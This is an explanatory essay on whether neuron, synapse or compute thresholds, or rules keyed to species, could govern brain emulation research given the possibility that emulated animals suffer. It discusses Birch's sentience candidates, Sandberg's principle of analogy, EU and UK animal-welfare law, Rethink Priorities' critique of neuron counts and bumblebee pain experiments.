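# Neuron counts, synapse counts and compute as limits on brain emulation

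## What would a size limit on brain emulations measure, and what is it meant to prevent?

Whole brain emulation is the attempt to copy a particular brain into software. Researchers scan the brain's structure in detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run it in the hope that it will behave much as the original animal would. No one has done this in full for any animal. So far, researchers have a handful of complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, of very small animals, chiefly the millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* and the fruit fly, and partial working models built on them. If a copy were good enough, it might be able to suffer, so some philosophers want a point at which this research must stop or go before a review board.

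A limit on brain emulation could be set by size or by species. A size rule takes effect when a model passes a set number of neurons (nerve cells), synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another) or computing operations. A species rule takes effect according to the animal whose brain the model copies. A size rule needs only a number, so it looks simpler, but the meaning of that number depends on the kind of model it describes.

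### Emulation and simulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, takes the word "emulation" from computing, where a program can stand in for a machine by reproducing its low-level functions. Sandberg and Bostrom use "simulation" for something that mimics a system's outward results, and "emulation" for something that mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description.

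They also give a stricter version. Suppose a system has a state *x*, which changes from moment to moment by a rule *f* that takes in the inputs *I*, and suppose a second function *g* turns the state into outputs *O*:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model has its own state *X*, update rule *F* and output function *G*. The model simulates the system if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if *F* is also the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This definition of emulation is meant to exclude models that have the wrong *F* but still produce the right outputs because *G* compensates for the error.

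Taken literally, this standard is too strict for brains. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny initial difference can grow until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model's behavior would then be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original might have behaved.

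*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, illustrates the distinction between emulation and imitation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, however, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there is none. A diary contains far less information than is needed to determine the state of its writer's brain, so many different mechanisms could have produced the same text.

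The diary model matters for size limits because it could be enormous without being a brain emulation. Large language models, for example, have far more adjustable connections than a fly has synapses, but they are not copies of a brain. Conversely, a small model could be an emulation. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists the requirements for a "minimal brain emulation": roughly all of the neurons, an accurate synapse-level connectome, diverse cell types, neuron models at least as detailed as point neurons (single units with no internal structure), and timing fine enough to capture individual spikes. A model of the worm's 300-odd neurons could meet that standard, while the largest human-scale simulation to date does not, because its builders had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan.

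Many researchers use "brain simulation" and "brain emulation" interchangeably. Below, "brain simulation" means any computer model of a brain or part of one, and "brain emulation" means a simulation that reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail.

### Why a copied brain might suffer

The philosopher Jonathan Birch makes the fullest case for concern in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). He defines sentience as the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, which requires no particular intelligence or ability to reflect on oneself. Because nobody can be certain which creatures are sentient, he bases policy on a weaker notion, the sentience candidate. A system is a candidate if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible for policymakers to ignore, and is rich enough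 to identify welfare risks and design precautions. An "investigation priority" is a system that does not yet qualify but might after more research. Birch considers all adult vertebrates and adult insects candidates, and nematode worms such as *C. elegans* investigation priorities.

Birch argues that emulations and animals should be judged by the same evidence. People treat a mouse or an insect as a sentience candidate largely because of how it behaves, for instance how it responds to injury. Birch concludes that a neuron-by-neuron emulation that behaved the same way would have to count as a candidate too. He grants that sentience may depend on processes finer than any needed to reproduce behaviour, in which case the emulation would act hurt without feeling anything. But he thinks we should not risk assuming this.

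He adds that emulated animals avoid a problem with language models. A system trained on human text has learned what people find convincing about feelings, so its talk of pain is little evidence that it feels any, whereas a copied mouse brain has had no such training. That seems right for a model built from the brain's wiring. The argument is weaker where modellers have tuned a network until its virtual body moves as the animal does, because they were then aiming for that behaviour.

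Demos built on a fruit fly connectome have already raised a version of this worry. In September 2026 Google Research and its partners released a connectome of the male fruit fly, and within weeks hobbyists had connected it to video games and desktop pets. Webb (2026), in the blog post *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, counts hundreds of such demos and has a nagging sense that something is wrong with them, even though he thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains are not conscious. His reason is that most of the demos whose code he could find do not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and the one that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber is overtrained on a single track and barely uses its visual input. The demos are also poor candidates for sentience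 by Birch's standard, since they do not reproduce what a fly does.

A more serious attempt comes from the company Eon Systems, which says a model of 125,000 fly neurons now controls a simulated body, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Eon aims to do the same with a mouse next, and then a human. Its fly model is based on a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues. Schons notes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that Shiu's team switched off most of the 2024 model's network to keep it from disturbing the feeding behaviour they were studying, and that the model did not fly, learn or socialise. Schons and Shiu are both co-authors of the 2025 survey, and Shiu holds equity in Eon.

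### Who has asked for limits

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, whose proposal Birch discusses, makes the most far-reaching demand. He wants a global ban until 2050 on all research that directly aims at artificial consciousness, or that indirectly and knowingly risks producing it. He fears a "suffering explosion", in which people create huge numbers of suffering beings, perhaps without noticing. Birch compares this to the fast-growing chicken breeds of the 1950s, which would have been easy to stop beforehand but are very hard to undo now that an industry depends on them.

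Others ask for less. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for judging how people treat virtual animals. *Can software suffer?* (2014), his publisher's summary of the paper, highlights his conclusion that modellers need to "safeguard against software suffering". In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he said that if an emulated animal brain could suffer, people ought to avoid making it suffer. Birch leans towards licensing. Companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates, or whose work carries even a small risk of creating them, would sign up to a code of practice. They would explain their reasons to an independent panel, immediately publish any behaviour that counts as a marker of sentience in animals, and disclose the number and kind of candidates they were producing.

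A limit on neurons per model caps the size of each emulated brain but not the number of copies a laboratory runs, and a suffering explosion depends on that number. A limit set between the sizes of a fly brain and a mouse brain would prohibit one mouse emulation but allow ten thousand fly emulations in parallel.

Birch also gives the clearest example of a species rule. He suggests that Metzinger's ban could cover any research that emulates, neuron by neuron, the nervous system of a biological sentience candidate. Given his list of candidates, the ban would then cover emulating a fly but not a worm.

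There is no real size rule to use as an example, so suppose an ethics board had to review any brain model with more than a million neurons. Whole-brain models of the worm, the fly and the newly hatched zebrafish would not need review, but a whole-brain model of the mouse would be far over the threshold.

### The numbers

Most of the counts below come from the web edition of the 2025 survey, which leaves several synapse totals blank. The human synapse count is especially uncertain. The LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* gives 170 trillion. Schons describes a simulation with 600 synapses per neuron as having five to ten times too few, which implies roughly 260 to 520 trillion across the whole brain.

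| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (adult worm) | about 300 | about 6,200 | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | no total yet | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Fruit fly (adult) | about 140,000 | about 50 million | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Honeybee | just under 1 million | no total given | common textbook figure, not in the 2025 survey |
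| Mouse | about 70 million | about 500 million per cubic millimetre | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Human | about 86 billion | roughly 170 to 520 trillion | neurons: Zanichelli and colleagues; synapses: *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* and Schons |
| African elephant | about 257 billion | no total given | Zanichelli and colleagues, citing a 2014 count |

The neuron counts of these animals are so far apart that small counting errors hardly matter for most of them, but such errors do matter near a threshold. For the fly, Eon's model has 125,000 neurons, the survey gives 140,000, and Webb reports 166,000 for the new male map, which includes the main nerve cord as well as the brain. Birch uses a round 100,000 neurons and puts the synapses at 100 million, twice the survey's figure. A limit of 150,000 neurons would cover an emulation of the fly's brain and nerve cord but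 exempt one of the brain alone.

Neurons also differ more than a count suggests. Birch describes how *C. elegans* steers towards a smell using a single neuron. One part of the neuron's axon, its long output fibre, tracks the position of the head, another part tracks the strength of the odour, and the neuron combines the two internally. A point-neuron model of the worm would have the same number of neurons but leave out that computation.

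### Existing rules

Searches of the web, preprints and news coverage found no law or published proposal that sets a neuron, synapse or compute limit for brain emulations. The searches did not cover the statute books, so a limit could exist in some country's regulations. The technical literature is an unlikely place to find one, since Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop and the 2025 survey both deliberately set ethics aside.

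Existing policy proposals favour criteria other than size. Birch argues that protections for animals should depend on markers of sentience, not on intelligence or brain size, and he warns that an emulated animal brain could be sentient without being especially intelligent. He models oversight on the British system for animal research, in which scientists must explain and justify their work to independent panel members. A size limit on emulations therefore has no detailed published defence, which makes it harder to assess fairly. Its main attraction is that a laboratory could calculate an emulation's size before running it, and nobody would first have to agree on whether flies feel pain.

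### Four tests for a rule

Neuron counts, synapse counts and compute are easy to measure, and a size limit uses them as proxies for sentience, which matters but is hard to measure. Species is also a proxy for sentience, and the same four questions apply to size and species.

1. Does the measure track sentience? A rule can go wrong by letting a sentient system through (a miss) or by stopping a system that feels nothing (a false alarm). If flies feel pain, a million-neuron limit misses every faithful fly emulation.
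2. Can people measure it? Two inspectors looking at the same model should arrive at the same answer, preferably before anyone runs it. The spread in the fly counts is a mild warning for neurons, and the threefold range for human synapses a stronger one.
3. Does it still hold when someone alters the model? The 2025 survey calls a model "whole brain" at 90% of the animal's neurons in the full text and at 95% in the web edition. Engineers can delete neurons, merge them, or join parts of different brains, and a rule is not worth much if a laboratory can duck it by trimming.
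4. What does it stop needlessly? Neuroscientists have mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex that contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. A simulation of it would have nearly as many neurons as a whole fly brain and ten times the synapses, yet few people would expect a crumb of visual cortex to suffer by itself. Birch's own test for lab-grown brain tissue turns on whether it has a working brainstem that regulates arousal, whatever the number of cells. Needless stops have a cost in live animals too, because he hopes that emulations might one day replace some of the experiments now done on them.

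## How would a rule keyed to species apply to a simulated brain?

A species rule relies on evidence from living animals. An injured mouse guards its wound, learns to avoid the place where it was hurt, and behaves more normally after a dose of painkiller. Its nerves carry damage signals to brain regions that combine them with other information. These facts make most people confident that a mouse can feel pain. The rule applies the same conclusion to a model of the mouse's brain, although nobody has injured the model or given it a painkiller.

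That step assumes that the model has kept whatever produces pain in a mouse. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* puts the burden of proof on anyone who doubts this, arguing that if one being deserves more moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between them must explain why. The main version of the argument compares AI systems with humans, and a weaker version compares them with mammals. Someone who would protect a mouse but not a faithful copy of its brain therefore has to name a relevant difference between the two.

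*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) reports an objection from the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum that consciousness may depend on how brains convert information between electrical and chemical form, and on the particular hardware that does it. If so, a neuron-by-neuron copy could act hurt without feeling anything, a possibility that Birch also grants. Nobody can rule this out at present, but supporters of a species rule need only show that the copy might feel what the animal feels and that the chance is too large to ignore.

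### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Sandberg turned this into a rule of conduct in his 2014 paper. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the rule is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it "correspondingly". This assumes only that an emulated mouse might feel something, but it places strict limits on experiments. Under this rule, if pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, then pinching the emulated tail is cruel too, and a laboratory should not do it without the kind of justification it would need for the live animal.

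His main reason is that the question may stay open for a long time. He told Live Science that he expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he prefers to be "better safe than sorry". He thinks relevant evidence will start to arrive only when people can question an emulated human. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, he adds that the lack of any known case of software suffering proves little, because no human has ever been software, and that software might even have experiences worse than suffering.

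The same article gives a second wording, which matters more for policy: emulations "should be treated as the corresponding animal system absent countervailing evidence". When asked what would count as such evidence, Sandberg first described a model whose internal electrical activity doesn't resemble the real animal's, which would suggest that the copy isn't close at all. He also said that a model in the equivalent of an epileptic seizure probably isn't conscious, though by then it would be close enough to the real thing to worry him a little. So the species sets a presumption that measurements of the model can overturn, but nobody can take those measurements until the model is running.

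Read literally, the principle also applies to almost nothing that now exists. Sandberg wrote it for faithful copies of one particular scanned brain, as he makes clear in *Can software suffer?*, so a rough model with fly wiring doesn't qualify. Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, says the field's main challenge today is turning the finished worm and fly connectomes into working emulations.

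The word "correspondingly" raises a different problem, because it gives an emulation only as much protection as the original animal receives. Ars Technica points out that even the strictest laboratory standards place few restrictions on work with invertebrates, so a laboratory could follow the principle and still do almost anything to an emulated worm or insect. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act also excludes some mammals, including farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most, and he sees no reason why simulated animals would fare better.

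People can pause an emulation, copy it or restore it from a backup, none of which they can do with a living animal. Sandberg sees an opportunity to give emulations virtual painkillers that work better than real ones, by leaving out the signals that correspond to pain. But pain is only one way to suffer, and he also worries about extremely monotonous virtual environments. *The Interests of Digital Minds* sensibly concludes that animal welfare guidelines can inspire rules for digital minds but can't simply be carried over.

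### Birch on worms and flies

Birch also gives a faithful copy the animal's standing, but he starts from graded categories. He classes adult insects as sentience candidates, so an adult fly emulation that behaved like a fly would be one too. On his view, it is reckless or negligent to make decisions that risk a candidate's suffering without considering which precautions would be proportionate, but candidate status alone doesn't prohibit anything.

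The worm is an investigation priority, which ranks below a sentience candidate. A worm emulation could inherit that status at most, which would be a reason to study it before restricting it. Birch's proposed licences might still apply, since even a small risk of creating a sentience candidate is enough to require a licence.

Birch's list can divide a single species, because he counts adult insects as candidates but insect larvae only as investigation priorities. Scientists finished a connectome of the fruit fly larva, with about 3,000 neurons, in 2023. A rule that named *Drosophila melanogaster* would treat the larva and the adult alike, whereas Birch would group a copy of the larva with the worm.

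In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch gave no single theory of consciousness more than a 50% chance of being correct. He thinks people should take seriously the theories that locate simple experience in the midbrain, a region deep beneath the cortex. Supporters of those theories tend to be sympathetic to the idea that bees are conscious, because a structure in the bee brain called the central complex does a similar job to the vertebrate midbrain. A fly emulation without a central complex would still be labelled a fly, but it would lack the structure behind one of the main reasons for suspecting that insects feel anything.

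Some enthusiasts for insect emulation share the concern. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) recommends building such models but accepts that an accurate one may well have some form of consciousness. It treats this as a chance to write ethical guidelines before anyone emulates a human. The paper supports the possibility of consciousness with integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system affect one another. That is an odd choice, because the theory's leading developers have argued that a conventional computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a brain perfectly.

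### How the law draws the line for living animals

European law already uses taxonomic groups to decide which animals to protect in experiments. Directive 2010/63/EU covers live vertebrates other than humans, and live cephalopods such as octopuses and squid. It also covers vertebrate larvae once they feed independently, and mammal foetuses from the last third of normal development. Its rules apply to any scientific use that may cause at least as much pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm as the skilled insertion of a needle. A laboratory then needs authorisation, and an evaluator weighs the expected harm against the expected benefit.

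The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 uses a similar list for a different purpose. It set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have paid proper attention to how their policies affect animals as sentient beings. The government's bill of May 2021 covered only vertebrates, but the environment department had already commissioned a team led by Birch at the London School of Economics to review the evidence of sentience in some invertebrates. The team examined more than 300 studies and in November 2021 recommended adding cephalopods and decapods, the order that includes crabs, lobsters and prawns. The government then amended the bill to include them.

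The review found very strong evidence of sentience in octopuses and strong evidence in true crabs. It found much less in some other decapods, partly because few scientists had looked, but still recommended covering the whole order. Birch's 2024 list is narrower on decapods, since it treats one suborder of prawns, the Dendrobranchiata, only as an investigation priority, but wider on insects, which neither law covers. A rule covering all decapods has a practical advantage because an inspector can recognise a decapod without assessing the evidence on pain.

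### What survives when there is no organism

Suppose a laboratory has a faithful emulation of a mouse and a regulator tries to apply the Directive to it. The word "live" excludes the emulation. If legislators deleted that word, some of the remaining provisions would work well. Evaluators could weigh harm against benefit as they do now, and they could apply the needle threshold by judging whether an input would hurt a living mouse at least as much as a needle would.

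The provisions on development would need rewriting, since a model that doesn't grow never starts feeding independently. Regulators could instead use the age of the scanned animal. Zebrafish larvae start feeding independently about five days after fertilisation, so the rule would cover an emulation of a six-day-old larva but not of a four-day-old one. The requirement that laboratories use as few animals as possible would be harder to adapt, because it isn't clear whether for software it should mean fewer copies, fewer runs or fewer simulated hours.

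The biggest obstacle to extending a species rule to emulations is that the Directive requires laboratories to use a satisfactory method without live animals where one exists. A good mouse emulation would be such a method, so the law would push scientists towards it. Legislators would first have to decide whether an emulated mouse is an alternative to animal experiments, a subject of them, or perhaps an inferior kind of both.

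The UK Act leaves less room for extension. Ministers can add invertebrates to its list by regulation, but not software, so covering emulations would probably take a new Act. The 2021 review is more useful because its eight criteria for judging whether a group of animals is sentient give some idea of how far the evidence carries over to a model.

| Criterion in the 2021 review | What a brain model could show |
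|---|---|
| Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli | Present only if the modellers include the sensory neurons or supply their signals from a virtual body |
| Brain regions that combine information from several senses | Copied along with the wiring |
| Pathways from those receptors to those regions | Traceable in the connectome, often more easily than in the animal |
| Painkillers or anaesthetics change the response to harm | The modeller has to program the drug's effect, so the result may only repeat the modeller's assumption |
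| The animal trades off harm against reward | Testable with a virtual body and a choice to make |
| It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound | Testable if the virtual body can be injured |
| It learns to link harm with a neutral signal | Impossible if the strengths of the connections are fixed |
| It seeks out painkillers when injured | Needs both learning and a simulated drug |

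Copying a connectome is enough for even a very crude model to meet the two criteria about brain regions and pathways. The behavioural criteria are harder to meet because someone has to run the model in a body and test it. If modellers trained the model to reproduce the animal's wound-tending, the test would show little, for the same reason that Birch would discount a marker that a system's designer was aiming for. Painkiller studies would be among the least persuasive evidence in software, although they are among the more persuasive in animals.

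### What makes a model "a mouse"?

A model's name isn't enough to determine its species. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a virtual rat and a virtual fly as examples of digital animals with bodies. For the rat, Merel and colleagues used reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training) to teach an artificial network to control a simulated rat body, but the network is not a copy of any rat's brain. The virtual fly instead starts from the animal's own wiring. Connectome data now allow researchers to simulate about 130,000 neurons in the fly's brain and 15,000 in its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord.

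It would be hard to tell these two apart with a rule based on behaviour. The same review discusses the "embodied Turing test", which a virtual animal passes if observers can't distinguish it from the living one in a virtual environment. The virtual rat might one day pass even though nothing inside it came from a rat. So a species rule has to depend on where the wiring came from. That would exclude the virtual rat, and the regulator would need some other reason to worry about it.

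Knowing which species the wiring came from does not settle how much of the brain the modellers copied. A rule that treated a model of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex as a mouse would stop a great deal of harmless neuroscience. Limiting the rule to models with a minimum share of the animal's neurons would help, but it also matters which neurons they are. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, holds around three-fifths of a mouse's neurons, so a model could include most of the mouse's neurons but no midbrain or cortex. Such a model would lack the most important part of the brain according to both the midbrain theories and the theories that give the central role to the cortex.

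Many models aren't based on any one animal. The worm wiring diagram published in 1986 combined images from several worms. Models of rodent cortex often generate their connections from statistics averaged over many animals, so no animal ever had the resulting circuit. Sandberg's principle fits such models poorly, since there is no original system to compare them with. A species rule works better because every donor was still a mouse or a rat.

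A wiring diagram also doesn't show how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each neuron fires. Shiu's team gave every neuron in its 2024 fly model the same basic electrical properties, though neurons in a real fly brain differ. Modellers also combine data from different species. Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann's widely used 2014 model of a patch of mammalian cortex combines anatomy from cats with recordings from rats and cats. Such models have no obvious species label.

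A workable definition might assign a model to a species if it copies most of the brain of one or more members, including the midbrain or its equivalent, and takes its connections mainly from them. This would exclude the virtual rat and the cube of cortex. It would include Shiu's fly model, despite its guessed electrical properties, if the wiring covers the central complex. Whether including it is a mistake depends on how much fidelity the regulator thinks sentience requires, which a definition based on origin doesn't specify.

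### How good is the label?

The main advantage of a species rule is that it uses evidence about sentience, which a neuron count alone doesn't provide. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Birch says it is unreasonable to recommend a precaution without any evidence that favours it over the alternatives. His example is someone who warns against using antibacterial soap on Tuesdays but not on Wednesdays, for fear of hurting bacteria. A rule that covers mouse emulations because mice show signs of pain meets that standard. The rule is also easy to state, and an inspector can look up which animal the connectome came from before anyone switches the model on.

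The main weakness of a rule keyed to species is that it gives a crude model and a faithful one the same label. A weekend project that connects the fly's wiring to a video game would count as a fly, and so would a model that reproduced the animal's whole range of behaviour. Regulators could reply that Sandberg's second wording already deals with this, since a developer could show that the model's activity looks nothing like a fly's. That would work for the obvious cases, but every hobbyist would have to produce such evidence. Regulators could instead apply the rule only to true emulations, but somebody would have to decide how faithful a copy must be, and the rule would no longer be easy to apply. I don't see a way around that trade-off for rules based on species alone.

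 Legislators who want to act before anyone builds a mouse emulation, as Birch recommends, would have to accept one cost or the other.

Taxonomic lines also reflect sympathy and habit. Neither the Directive nor the UK Act covers insects, and the US law covers hamsters but not most laboratory rats, although no evidence suggests that hamsters feel more. The evidence also favors some species over others. Birch told 80,000 Hours that intelligent animals have more ways to demonstrate their sentience, so an octopus can show scientists far more than a snail can. A snail emulation would be judged on the same scant evidence as the snail. Defenders of taxonomic lines can answer that legislators can move them, as the UK did for crabs within months of the 2021 review. That is only partly reassuring, because animal welfare groups had pressed for the review, and few people campaign for snails.

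Scientists who hope to replace animal experiments raise a different objection. If an emulated mouse needs the same authorisation as a living one, a laboratory has less reason to switch. Sandberg has also warned, according to io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, that accurate simulations will probably require tests on real animals first, so animals would be harmed to develop a technology that the rule then discourages. This is a fair objection to copying the existing rules wholesale. It is weaker against a rule that gives a lighter review to laboratories that do what only software allows, such as removing the pain signals before the experiment starts. Those laboratories would still have to show that the emulation had no other way to suffer.

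## How well do neuron counts track sentience across animals?

A regulator who wants a rule based on species must first decide which animals can suffer. If animals with more neurons are more likely to be sentient, the regulator could use neuron counts instead of debating that question. But most defenders of neuron counts have argued that animals with more neurons matter more, not that they are more likely to be sentient.

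### Likelihood and weight

Philosophers use "moral weight" to mean how much an animal's good and bad experiences should count when added up alongside those of other species. This is a separate question from whether the animal feels anything at all. Someone might be almost sure that a shrimp feels pain but think its pain counts for a thousandth of a person's, or doubt that shrimp feel anything but think that any pain they do feel counts as much as ours.

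A neuron-count threshold makes sense only if animals below it have a chance of sentience low enough to ignore. It isn't enough for that chance to rise with the number of neurons, because a smooth rise gives no reason to draw the line at any particular number.

Moral weight fits a sliding scale, with more scrutiny for larger models, better than it fits a threshold. If moral weight is proportional to neuron count, about 614,000 fruit flies together have as much moral weight as one human. A defender of thresholds could argue that whatever a small brain feels carries too little weight to matter, but that argument supports a limit on the total number of neurons a laboratory simulates, not a limit on each model.

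### The case for counting neurons

Neuron counts are attractive partly because scientists can estimate them with existing methods, whereas nobody can measure pain directly. Economists similarly use income as a proxy for human welfare, knowing that it is a poor measure for any one person but useful across millions.

Ranking animals by neuron count also gives an order that looks roughly right to most people. Humans have more neurons than chimpanzees, chimpanzees more than dogs, dogs more than chickens and chickens more than fruit flies. If the order matches common judgement about these animals, it might help with animals such as mink, about which most people have no firm opinion.

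The philosopher William MacAskill suggests in *What We Owe the Future* that people could weight animals' interests by neuron count "as a very rough heuristic". He reasons that conscious pain comes from activity in neurons, so it shouldn't matter much whether those neurons belong to one human or to four hundred chickens. The philosopher Mark Budolfson and the economist Dean Spears propose using neuron counts to estimate how much well-being different species are capable of. The blogger Scott Alexander applied the idea to diet. He estimated that cows have six times as many cortical neurons as chickens, then rounded up to treat a cow as worth twenty chickens. He still found that switching from chicken to beef spares animals, because one cow provides as many calories as 135 chickens. None of these writers thinks that neurons matter in themselves, and some see counts as a stopgap until there is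 a better measure.

There is also a scientific case for using neuron counts, based on intelligence. Neurons process information in the brain, so more of them should allow more processing. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) argue that the absolute number of neurons in the cerebral cortex tracks cognitive ability across mammals better than older measures do. The main older measure compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It ranks capuchin monkeys above great apes, although the apes behave more flexibly.

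The most useful argument for a threshold is that an animal in pain must at least represent where its body is damaged, register how bad the damage is, and connect that information to what it does next. Each of these takes some neurons, so there must be some number below which pain is impossible. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish what the number is, and nobody has shown that the number is anywhere near a million.

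More neurons might also make experiences stronger. An animal with more neurons devoted to feeling could perhaps distinguish more grades of good and bad. The philosopher Henry Shevlin has described two possibilities: the extra grades might extend the range, so that the worst pain gets worse, or they might only divide the same range more finely, like adding millimetre marks to a ruler. A larger brain would be capable of more suffering only in the first case, and there is no particular reason to think that case more likely.

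### Rethink Priorities' case against

Between 2021 and 2022 the research organisation Rethink Priorities studied how charities and funders should compare the welfare of different species. Adam Shriver wrote the project's report on neuron counts. The report is about moral weight, so its conclusions don't automatically hold for a sentience threshold, but several of its arguments apply to both.

In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can’t Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver first considers what weighting welfare by neuron count would imply. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so one unit of human welfare would be worth about 390 units of chicken welfare. He compares raising the welfare of ten humans by two points each with doing the same for 5,000 chickens. The humans gain 20 points. He calculates a weighted gain of 12.82 points for the chickens and concludes that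 the humans should come first, but the correct figure is about 25.6 (10,000 points divided by 390), so the chickens should come first under this rule. The mistake doesn't affect his argument.

He objects to the argument from intelligence on two grounds. First, neuron counts predict intelligence only loosely, because a brain's processing power also depends on how many connections each neuron has, how far and how fast signals travel, and how soon a neuron can fire again. Some of these factors favour small brains, which use more energy per gram and can sustain a higher rate of firing. Second, intelligence is a doubtful guide to moral weight. Few people think a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on a test, and an intelligent animal may suffer less if it understands that the pain will soon end.

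He then looks for direct evidence that more neurons mean more feeling and finds little. In one experiment, people who received painful stimulation for twenty minutes a day over eight days developed more grey matter in several brain regions. But studies of chronic pain most often find less brain volume in the regions associated with pain. Scans of brain activity don't support a simple count either. In 2013 Tor Wager and colleagues trained an algorithm that could tell from a brain scan, with over 90% accuracy, whether someone was in acute physical pain. It had to use decreases in activity in some areas as well as increases in others.

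Shriver also imagines a tiny network in which one neuron triggers another directly, then replaces that link with a chain of five extra neurons, each of which always fires the next. The new network has 62.5% more neurons but gives the same output for every input. If moral weight were proportional to neuron count, the new network would matter 62.5% more, with no observable difference to support the claim. Shriver concedes that evolution and development tend to remove such redundant neurons from real brains. Programmers face no such pressure, so the example is more realistic for software than for the animals he had in mind.

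The argument about machinery is the strongest. Shriver accepts that every capacity relevant to welfare needs some minimum number of neurons. But he replies that if the capacities are what matter, people should test animals for them instead of guessing from a neuron count. Bees pass tests that scientists once thought required large brains, such as recognising by sight an object they know only by touch.

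This reply needs adjusting for emulations, because researchers can count a model's neurons before running it but can't test its capacities until it runs. They can, however, test the animal that it copies. The need for advance warning is therefore a reason to count neurons only if evidence about the animal is missing or the model doesn't copy a particular animal.

Shriver sees some use for neuron counts. He thinks they are better than the usual practice in economics, which gives animals no weight, though he adds that almost any method would be. He recommends using them as one part of a weighted score, along with evidence about what the animal can learn and do, and he admits that nobody has worked out the weights. Rethink Priorities reaches the same conclusion, and this approach seems right for deciding how to spend a charity's money. A regulator who wants a threshold also needs the score to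 include a judgment of how likely the animal is to feel anything. Otherwise, the score will rank animals without showing where review should start.

### Small brains and pain

Insects are the hardest case for a count-based threshold, because their brains have about a million neurons or fewer and the evidence that they might feel pain has grown quickly. Some of the best-known evidence comes from *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022), which tested whether bees would put up with painful heat in return for better food.

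The researchers let 41 bees from eight colonies forage one at a time among four feeders. Two feeders always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group, and a different colour marked each pair. All the feeders were at room temperature in the first phase. In the second, the researchers heated the two constant 40% feeders to 55 °C, which is hot enough to harm a bee.

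When all four feeders held 40% sugar, the two heatable feeders received half the bees' visits when they were cool and 30% when they were hot. The weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often bees went to the hot ones. By the end, landings without feeding had fallen by more than half, which suggests that the bees had learned to use colour or position and no longer had to sample each feeder.

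The learning matters because it means the bees were weighing remembered costs and benefits in the brain, whereas a simple reflex would respond only to heat the bee was feeling at that moment. However, the key statistical comparison was fairly marginal (p = 0.039), and every bee went through the unheated phase first, so changes over time could have contributed. Gibbons and colleagues say the result is consistent with a capacity for pain but doesn't prove it.

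Evidence from honeybees points the same way, with similar caveats. According to *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, honeybees learn to link a cue with an electric shock or burst of heat and to avoid places where they received shocks. *Honeybee Sentience*, a review written for European policymakers, adds that injured honeybees groom their wounds for long periods and that opioids change how they learn to avoid harm. It describes both as protective reflexes and leaves open whether bees suffer. It also says that honeybees make the kind of trade-offs that led the EU to protect cephalopods.

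*Genotypic trade-off between appetitive and aversive capacities in honeybees* measured how 226 bees responded to heat and sugar. The share that extended their stings rose from 17% to 96% as the temperature increased. A reflex could produce this graded response to harm, so it isn't good evidence of sentience. The trade-off in the title refers to differences between genetic lines, not to a bee choosing between food and pain.

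Some of the evidence can be read more sceptically. *Do Insects Have Emotions?* discusses experiments in which bumblebees became more willing to try an ambiguous option just after receiving an unexpected drop of sugar. Some scientists took this as a sign of something like optimism, but the paper argues that the sugar may simply have made the bees more motivated to feed. Similarly, the bees in the heat experiment could have had two competing drives without feeling either. That could be true, but the same doubt would apply to a mouse that made the same choice, and most people don't accept it for mice.

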